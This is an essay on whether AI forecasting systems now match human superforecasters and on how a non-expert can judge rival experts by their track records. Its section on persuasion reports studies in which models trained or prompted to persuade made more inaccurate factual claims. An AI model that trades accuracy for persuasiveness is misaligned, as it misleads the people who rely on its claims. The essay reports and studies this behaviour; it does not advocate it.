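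The institute had extended the linear trend to predict that AI would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August. Both predictions were close. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July one ranked above them on market questions.

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute considers the July results more consistent with AI and superforecasters being equally accurate than with AI being better. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would fall at least this far behind them by chance 41% of the time.

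### Whether the comparison is fair

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected to the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that all the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute therefore has to compare them with today's AI forecasts by estimating how hard each set of questions was, and it admits that these estimates become less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

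Good Judgment's further complaint, that the superforecasters worked largely alone, is only partly right. Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of their nine days. But unlike forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the superforecasters could not keep updating their forecasts for months afterwards.

A more serious problem is that AI systems can copy the market price. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, reliably beat it. A program that only repeated the price would have ranked near the top,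 so a good score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

Metaculus has a more recent comparison. It pays ten of its most accurate forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to answer the same questions as AI bots, and hides their answers from the bots. It then combines the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on other questions. The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave the actual outcome. An average of −20.03 means that the bots' probability for the actual outcome was typically e^(−0.2003), or 82%, of the Pros' probability.

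| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the outcome as a share of the Pros' |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The Pros' lead in each of the last two tournaments could easily be chance, but they still did well as individuals. Metaculus found that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four did so in summer.

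The Metaculus Cup is an open contest of about fifty questions. A bot came fourth in the autumn 2025 Cup, and another, from Preseen, came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen but warns that these are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. Luck matters in such a short contest. Only two of the ten highest-ranked people from spring were in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th.

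### Did forecasting lag behind mathematics?

The answer depends on which people we compare the models with. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, just after the tournament in which the Pros beat the bots by the widest margin. AI took about another year to match superforecasters.

But Olympiad contestants are schoolchildren, while superforecasters are among the best adult forecasters. In June 2026 AI still fell short of top mathematicians on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems. The best model scored 6 (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). AI matched superforecasters a few weeks later, a year after it had matched the best teenage mathematicians. It then surpassed professional mathematicians on the most famous problems, solving Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

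AI may not pull ahead in forecasting as it has in mathematics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is near, predicted that AI would never do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that part of the uncertainty about such events is irreducible and that the best people are already close to the limit. Proofs have no comparable limit, because whether a statement is provable doesn't depend on the mathematician's skill. Scott Alexander expects the trend to make bots much better forecasters than the best people by mid-2027, which would be strong evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction.

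### Comparing one model with another

Karger and colleagues compared the forecasting error of 17 models with their ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Those votes measure how much people like a model's answers, which is closer to eloquence than to mathematical skill. The correlation was −0.68, so models with more popular answers tended to forecast better. Forecasting error had almost the same correlation, −0.67, with the computing power used in training. On their trend line, ten times the computing power went with a Brier score about 0.028 lower.

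Researchers calculated that language models would match superforecasters at an Arena rating of about 1,406. Leading models passed that rating in early 2025 but still trailed superforecasters in October. This doesn't refute the estimate, because its uncertainty range extended to 1,633, but it shows that a strong correlation can be of little use in predicting when models will catch up.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) comes closest to comparing models' mathematical skill with their forecasting accuracy. Models predicted how much money new ventures would raise, and those with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, tended to rank the ventures more accurately. When exam scores were one standard deviation higher, the correlation between predictions and results was about 0.15 higher. Scores on a test of broad knowledge and a test of programming showed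 no clear relationship with accuracy. About two fifths of the exam's questions are mathematical, so the result suggests a link between forecasting accuracy and difficult reasoning but does not isolate mathematics. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

Metaculus's own bots allow a fairer comparison because they all use the same instructions. In each of eight pairs, Metaculus ran the same model with normal and high reasoning, and the high-reasoning version was more accurate every time. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.56 to 11.32. More reasoning also helps models with mathematics, so mathematical skill and forecasting accuracy seem to have something in common. The result also resembles a finding from the Good Judgment Project, where people who spent longer on a question made better forecasts.

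Better mathematics did not guarantee better forecasts, though. GPT-5.2 is much better at mathematics than o3, which OpenAI released eight months earlier. In the spring tournament, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 8.62 and o3 scored 8.46, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

Mathematics and forecasting could be highly correlated across successive models even if neither skill produces the other, because newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training, which improve nearly everything at once. If each skill had a correlation of 0.9 with a model's release date, their correlation with each other would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 even if nothing else connected them. Similarly, taller children read better on average in a sample aged 5 to 15, but height is little use for finding the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds.

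The minister's two advisers are more like members of that class, since neither is a later version of the other built with a hundred times the computing power. People also have limited time, so a great mathematician may have spent years on proofs that another person spent following politics, whereas a developer can train a model on both. The 0.68 figure for language models is therefore no reason to raise the 0.22 estimate for reasoning ability in the Good Judgment Project.

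### What specialised systems add

Most of the AI systems that compete with superforecasters are ordinary models inside a program that manages their research. The program splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects several forecasts and combines them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes Alexander's test of one such system, made by FutureSearch, in July 2026. He asked how likely respiratory infections among Americans were to halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, citing 212 sources, after a five-minute run that cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

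Estimates of how much these programs help vary widely. Metaculus has put the benefit at about nine months of progress in the underlying models, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts it at about six. But Harford reports that models without special tuning score a little over 61 on the ForecastBench index, compared with 68.8 for the best specialised system, a difference of about 0.055 in Brier score. The institute has estimated that models improve by 0.016 a year, so the gap would equal more than three years of progress. Some of the gap probably reflects news and market prices that the plain models didn't have.

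It is also unclear which part of the program matters most. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on one specialised system, argues that effective search is probably the most important component. But access to recent news did not improve the forecasts of the models Karger and colleagues tested in 2024, and Metaculus has found no search provider clearly better than the rest.

Newer models seem to benefit more from the program built around them. At the start of 2025, a bot with one simple set of instructions won Metaculus's tournament. In spring 2026, the best such bot came 18th out of 173. From a survey of bot makers, Metaculus concluded that the surrounding program matters much more when everyone uses a leading model. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots that spring, so a large research budget isn't essential. Among people too, working methods such as teamwork and frequently updating forecasts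 were associated with larger gains in accuracy than high test scores were.

Adding more bots to a team helps only up to a point. In summer, the ten best bots together scored −0.26 against the Pros, while all 274 together scored −12.08. A government would probably get better forecasts by first checking which AI systems had been accurate than by averaging every AI forecast it could buy.

### Training models to persuade

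Researchers can make a language model more eloquent and see whether it becomes less accurate, which they can't easily do with a person. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. They had 19 models argue for one side of 707 political issues in written conversations, and measured how far people's opinions moved. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

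Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Making a model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual mattered less. The successful methods worked mainly by getting models to make more factual claims. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. For example, telling GPT-4o to concentrate on providing information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

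This evidence is more direct than any available about human speakers, because the researchers chose each model's training and instructions. It does not show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, because a model that has to produce many facts in a short conversation may run out of accurate ones. The experiments also did not measure forecasting.

GPT-4.5's claims in these conversations were less accurate on average than those of GPT-3.5, a much older and weaker model. Yet GPT-4.5 was also the best forecaster in the institute's results of October 2025. The same model can give good probabilities when asked for a forecast and get many facts wrong when told to win an argument. A minister who uses AI for advice should therefore ask it for a probability rather than the best case for a policy.

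She should also expect the best case to be convincing. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI is now more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation, but it has only about equalled the best people at forecasting.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

The tournaments provide little evidence about whether AI can make the conditional forecasts that ministers need. Alexander, who spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2026, reports that they had tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. They expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

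The institute does not seem to have published that test, but the original ForecastBench results suggest the same conclusion. Half of the 1,000 questions paired two events and required a probability for each combination, such as both happening or only the first. These probabilities imply conditional ones. For example, if a model gives a 40% chance that a government will require AI licences, and an 8% chance that it will do so and a major cyberattack will follow, the implied chance of an attack if there are licences is 20% (8 / 40).

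The superforecasters did not answer the paired questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate forecasts, treating the two events as independent. Even this crude method scored 0.076, better than the best model's 0.130. The gap was about twice as large as on single questions. The models were from 2024, and Alexander says the institute is working on a new test that should give a better measure within months.

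Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. Alexander suggests that AI could reduce this problem by making a forecast for every combination of the relevant circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for AI. The method would still fail if the forecaster left out an important circumstance, and Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

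Nobody can replay real history to see what difference a decision made, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also presents a forecasting test set in a simulated world. A model that confuses correlation with causation in a game would probably do so in politics, but success in a game would be weaker evidence of how it would do in politics, because real societies don't run on a fixed set of rules.

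ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but its published comparison with superforecasters covered only 7 to 180 days. The three-year forecasts from 2024 can't be checked until 2027, and the ten-year ones until 2034.

AI systems have also been poor at forecasting AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one in September, so the forecast scored 0.90 on ForecastBench's scale, where a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The AI forecasters' fault may have come from people. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice encourages the same mistake superforecasters made about AI in 2022.

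Alexander has found it hard to decide how far to trust AI forecasters on such questions. He asked two of them for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system put it at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that is putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he did not give up hope. He reasoned that AI forecasters had proved themselves on different kinds of questions, and that AI experts had predicted AI better than superforecasters had. Both points are fair, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they really challenged his views.

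## What a track record can show about whom to trust

Alexander had two forecasters with good records and still could not decide whether to believe them about a treaty. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the general difficulty the novice/expert problem, in which someone who lacks the knowledge to judge a question has to decide which of two rival experts to believe. Plato raised it in a dialogue where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a fake one. The answer matters for deference, which means moving one's belief towards another person's because that person holds it.

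### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what qualified people think of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

A novice usually can't check the premises of a technical argument, but Goldman thinks she can still learn something from a debate. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a much poorer sign, because coaching can produce them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can tell real superiority from polish. He expects well-prepared debaters to always outshine genuine experts, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. The experiments on overconfident advisers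 mostly support Levy, and a debate about AI in 2045 is an especially bad test because neither speaker's predictions can be checked yet.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose each expert is three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. One expert's belief should then multiply a novice's odds by 3, and five independent experts' beliefs should multiply them by 3⁵ = 243. If four of the five repeat the fifth's opinion, the odds only triple. Goldman shows that imperfect copying can also add nothing. For example, a follower who adopts the leader's opinion 80% of the time adds no evidence if he is just as likely to adopt it when it is false as when it is true.

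Opinions about AI risk are far from independent. Many people who work on the subject came to it through the writing of Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who formed their views separately. Sceptics read one another too. Levy adds that scientists must rely on one another's work, and that it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from herd behaviour.

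Credentials are easy to check, but both of the minister's advisers probably have them. Levy notes that people on both sides of long-running disputes usually have excellent credentials. Even Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the people casting doubt on climate science.

An adviser's interests are also fairly easy to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. (Part of the difference may be because companies sponsored research on more promising drugs.) AI company leaders and campaigners both have something to gain, but the leaders' recent forecasts of AI's abilities were better than most. An adviser's interests are a good reason to look for other evidence, but they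 don't show that she is wrong.

Goldman thinks past records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. In 2000 few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such answers right in advance must know something that other people don't, even if the novice never learns what it is. The novice can then extend some trust to the people this expert trained or recommends.

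Levy replies that people in lasting disputes also disagree about who was right in the past. Economists and epidemiologists still argue about whether lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic did more good than harm, so an outsider can't easily score either side. In AI, people similarly disagree about how to grade Kurzweil's predictions. Levy also argues that if a track record could settle a dispute, people would usually have used it already.

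That last argument is less convincing for AI, because hardly anyone had a long record of scored AI forecasts before 2022. Forecasters can also avoid many quarrels by agreeing on a test beforehand, as Litt and Besiroglu did. A minister has no time to arrange this, but an organisation that writes clear questions and keeps the scores could do it for her. That would fit Levy's conclusion that we should stop asking novices to judge between experts and work on making novices' trust better placed.

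### The argument for trusting brilliant people

Levy compares novices who referee between experts to "epistemic trespassers", who are real experts passing judgement on questions outside their own field. A mathematician who forecasts unemployment is trespassing in this sense. Her admirers could defend her with an argument that has four premises:

1. Mathematical ability helps people understand arguments about AI.
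2. People who understand the arguments make better forecasts.
3. The improvement is large compared with other differences between forecasters.
4. All of this holds for forecasts about AI, including forecasts decades ahead.

Ability almost certainly helps with technical arguments, such as why more computing power makes a model better. It probably helps less with arguments about hospital insurance or employment law, where the main difficulty is knowing the facts.

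Understanding arguments probably improves forecasts on average, but it isn't enough to make them accurate. In the 2023 project on AI risk, the sceptics and the worried experts understood one another's arguments but still ended far apart on the chance of a catastrophe. Their estimates can't both be good, so many people in at least one group understood the arguments and still made poor forecasts.

Ability can also correlate only weakly with accuracy even if both correlate fairly strongly with understanding. Suppose both of those correlations are 0.5 and ability improves accuracy only through understanding. The correlation between ability and accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is close to what researchers found in the large tournaments.

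The weakest premise, at least for choosing between two advisers, is that greater ability makes forecasts much more accurate. In those tournaments, ability explained only about 5% of the differences in accuracy, and past performance predicted accuracy much better. Some newer studies of the general public found a much stronger link with ability, but two professors seldom differ in ability as much as two people picked at random. Exceptional talent might have a larger effect, since nobody has measured it, but Tao's dates for AI in mathematics give little support to that idea.

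There is little evidence on whether the argument extends to AI or to distant dates. Superforecasters have higher fluid intelligence than the average forecaster, yet they predicted AI progress less accurately than AI experts did. Nobody has scored a large group of brilliant people on forecasts over decades. Someone could therefore accept the rest of the argument and still have no good reason to believe a mathematician's prediction of when mass unemployment will come.

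### How many forecasts a record needs

A record is stronger evidence than brilliance only if it is long enough. Suppose one adviser's average Brier score is 0.05 better than the other's. That is a substantial gap, about the same as the one between superforecasters and the public in ForecastBench's first results, once we double those scores to count both outcomes. On a single question, luck can easily hide it. Say that the difference between the advisers' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.3/√*n*. By the usual 95% standard, the gap has to be at least 1.96 times as large as that:

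*n* = (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.05)² ≈ 138

Even 138 questions may not be enough. If the advisers' true gap is 0.05, luck will make the observed gap smaller than that about half the time, and the test will then fail to separate them. An 80% chance of separating them requires about 283 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that tournament organisers with enough resources do something similar, starting with thousands of forecasters, asking 100 or more questions that close within six to nine months, and then picking the top 2%.

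These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. Faster progress than expected in 2025 and 2026 favored optimists on questions about mathematics, programming and company revenue all at once. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, then *n* questions provide only as much information as *n* / (1 + 0.1 × (*n* − 1)) independent ones. For 138 questions, that is 138 / 14.7, or about nine. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed ten.

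A minister doesn't need 95% confidence to prefer one adviser to another. The table shows how often the better forecaster would be ahead, assuming the same gap of 0.05 and an average difference that follows a bell curve.

| Questions | Better forecaster ahead, if questions are independent | Better forecaster ahead, if their correlation is 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 65% | 62% |
| 20 | 77% | 67% |
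| 138 | 97% | 70% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 70% |

She learns more from twenty unrelated questions than from a thousand that all depend on how fast AI improves. The figures of 0.3 and 0.1 are illustrations, and the lesson doesn't depend on their exact values. A good record on AI should cover years of both slow and fast progress, and include questions about laws, hospitals and wages as well as test scores.

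### How records mislead

A long list of successful predictions is weak evidence of skill if someone picked them after the outcomes were known. A futurist who is right half the time can make 40 predictions and later publish only the 20 that came true. Vague wording has a similar effect, as the quarrel over Yudkowsky's unscored claims showed. A claim with several possible meanings can usually be matched to whatever happened.

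Developers can quickly give an AI system a long track record by asking it about past events as if they had not happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information from after the supposed forecast date can leak into such tests. It adds that high scores may not carry over to real forecasting, for example because developers have tuned the system to the benchmark.

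Even an honest record can be due to luck if we noticed the forecaster only because she was right. A reader of the LessWrong post *Evaluating expertise* points out that if millions of people play the stock market and 29 get rich, we have to consider all the attempts before crediting the 29 with skill. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. Many people made bold claims about AI before 2022, and those who predicted rapid progress now look prescient. A fair test would list the forecasters before the results come in and score all of them.

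The hardest problem is that track records cover short periods, while many policies depend on forecasts over long ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risks badly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They suggest several additional ways to score forecasters but accept that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

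In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, forecasters' accuracy on the first questions to resolve was not clearly related to their beliefs about the risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to compare the same people's accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050. Until those results are in, a superforecaster's record is good evidence that their forecasts for next year will be accurate, but only weak evidence for their forecasts about the 2040s.

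### Substitutes when the answer is decades away

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

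The method can also reward laziness. In the researchers' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. All three could win by answering zero. That strategy fails if everyone knows that Anna always does her best, because Bob and Charlie then have to match her. People may also leave out facts they think the other team doesn't know. Large teams reduce this risk. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

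In June 2021 the researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. They randomly assigned people to three groups, which were told that prizes would depend on accuracy, on closeness to superforecasters' forecasts, or on a lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups had almost the same median error, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, people rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy. So reciprocal scoring seems to make people try. But the forecasts were for less than four weeks ahead, so the experiment can't show that a group's consensus about 2100 is right.

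In the 2022 tournament, people predicted how both superforecasters and experts would answer. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar compared everyone's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 with the estimates of the people who best predicted others' answers.

| Group | Median estimate, everyone | Median estimate, best fifth at predicting others |
| --- | --- | --- |
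| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

There are several reasons to be cautious about this apparently good evidence for the sceptics. The best fifth of the experts was only five people. Superforecasters, a small community who have discussed forecasting together for years, scored better overall because they were better at predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Someone who assumes others think as she does will also score well whenever her view is typical, so the method may partly reward having ordinary opinions.

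A survey on another subject found no such pattern. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, and tested whether those who were better at predicting their colleagues' answers held different views from the rest. Four of about 50 correlations passed the usual test of significance, and chance alone would produce two or three. None passed a stricter test that adjusted for the number of comparisons. If anything, the better predictors expected faster change. Caviola and Saad suggest that some people may have predicted well because they guessed who else was in the sample.

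Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for conditional forecasts, because Karger and colleagues also changed how they word the questions. They ask people to suppose that the government adopts a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. A forecaster who considers AI licences this way doesn't have to wonder which alarming incident led to them, so the difference between her forecasts with and without licences is her estimate of their effect. During the pandemic, the researchers had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimate how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. They report that the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight, although nobody can observe what would have happened without each policy.

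An observer can also look for questions that will close soon and on which people with different long-term views disagree. These are surprisingly rare. The tournament's most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Superforecasters and experts did disagree about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom says so, an observer should multiply her odds in favour of the experts by 9. If he doesn't, as both groups expected, she should multiply them by 0.91 / 0.99, or about 0.92, which hardly changes them.

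Much of the disagreement about extinction remained when the organisers asked people, after the tournament, to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards.

Public bets make people name odds and agree on terms. But each bet covers only one question, and long-term bets are awkward to arrange. If two people each put $100 in a drawer for twenty years, the winner gets $200, but could have had $265 by investing $100 at 5% a year. They would have to invest the stakes or bet their reputations instead. A refusal to bet is also hard to interpret, because some people dislike gambling or can't spare the money.

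The simplest substitute is to average several forecasts. Suppose one adviser gives a 70% chance that AI will do most office work by a certain date, and the other gives 10%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.18 and 1.62, an average of 0.90, while the average forecast of 40% scores 0.72. If it doesn't, they score 0.98 and 0.02, an average of 0.50, and the 40% forecast scores 0.32. Either way, the minister does 0.18 better by averaging the two forecasts than she could expect to do by choosing an adviser at random.

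Averaging does not remove mistakes that the forecasters share, and when probabilities are small, the result depends heavily on the method of averaging. The simple average of the two groups' final medians in the 2023 project, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer to convert the probabilities to odds, multiply them and take the square root, which gives 1.7%. But the minister may not need to choose between these figures. When the 2022 tournament's organisers asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 among dangers to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

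### When to judge the argument instead

In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander argues that even on questions nobody can score, at some point we have to trust reasonable people who have forecast well before and have no incentive to mislead us. It is hard to suggest anyone better to ask, but the argument is weakest for events unlike any they have forecast before.

Suppose one forecaster does well in ordinary years because she assumes that the world changes slowly. Another has a theory of how AI will start to improve itself, which doesn't help her with ordinary questions. If the theory is correct, the theorist's forecasts will be far better than her rival's when the change comes, but even a long record on questions about elections or oil prices would not have shown this beforehand. Everyone with a mistaken theory can make the same excuse for a poor record. The minister could ask the theorist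 to name something that her theory makes likely within two years and that other people doubt. If she can't, her theory may still be true, but she has given outsiders little reason to adopt her probabilities.

*Evaluating expertise* calls judging people only by their past accuracy a "black box" method, and contrasts it with a "clear box" method that examines how they reason. The clear box method is useful when someone has no record, and it helps to show which questions a good record is relevant to. If a forecaster predicted AI test scores well by extending graphs, the minister has reason to trust her about next year's scores, but much less reason to trust her about whether companies will replace their staff.

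The philosopher Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* and questions deference to experts in general. He argues that under uncertainty, experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. This seems too strong for forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, the educated public did far worse than either experts or superforecasters, so most people would forecast better by deferring to almost any of the participants. But the typical participant did not beat simple rules such as extending a trend, so Mizrahi has a point that expertise sometimes adds little.

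Judging an argument directly works best when outsiders can check its weak step. Goldman distinguishes statements that only experts can assess from those that anyone can, and many technical forecasts contain both. Churchill did not need physics to question Lindemann's assumption that even the last bombers delivered would have time to fly all their raids. A hospital manager who didn't know how a neural network works could have told Hinton's audience that radiologists do more than read scans.

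Readers who believe they can judge arguments about AI can test themselves. For each question, a reader writes down her own probability before looking at anyone else's, then records the average forecast of a good group of forecasters. Once enough questions have closed, she can compare her Brier scores with the group's. If hers are worse, she should usually act on the group's figures. She should still write down her own forecast first, because if people all copy one another, their average reflects only one person's opinion.
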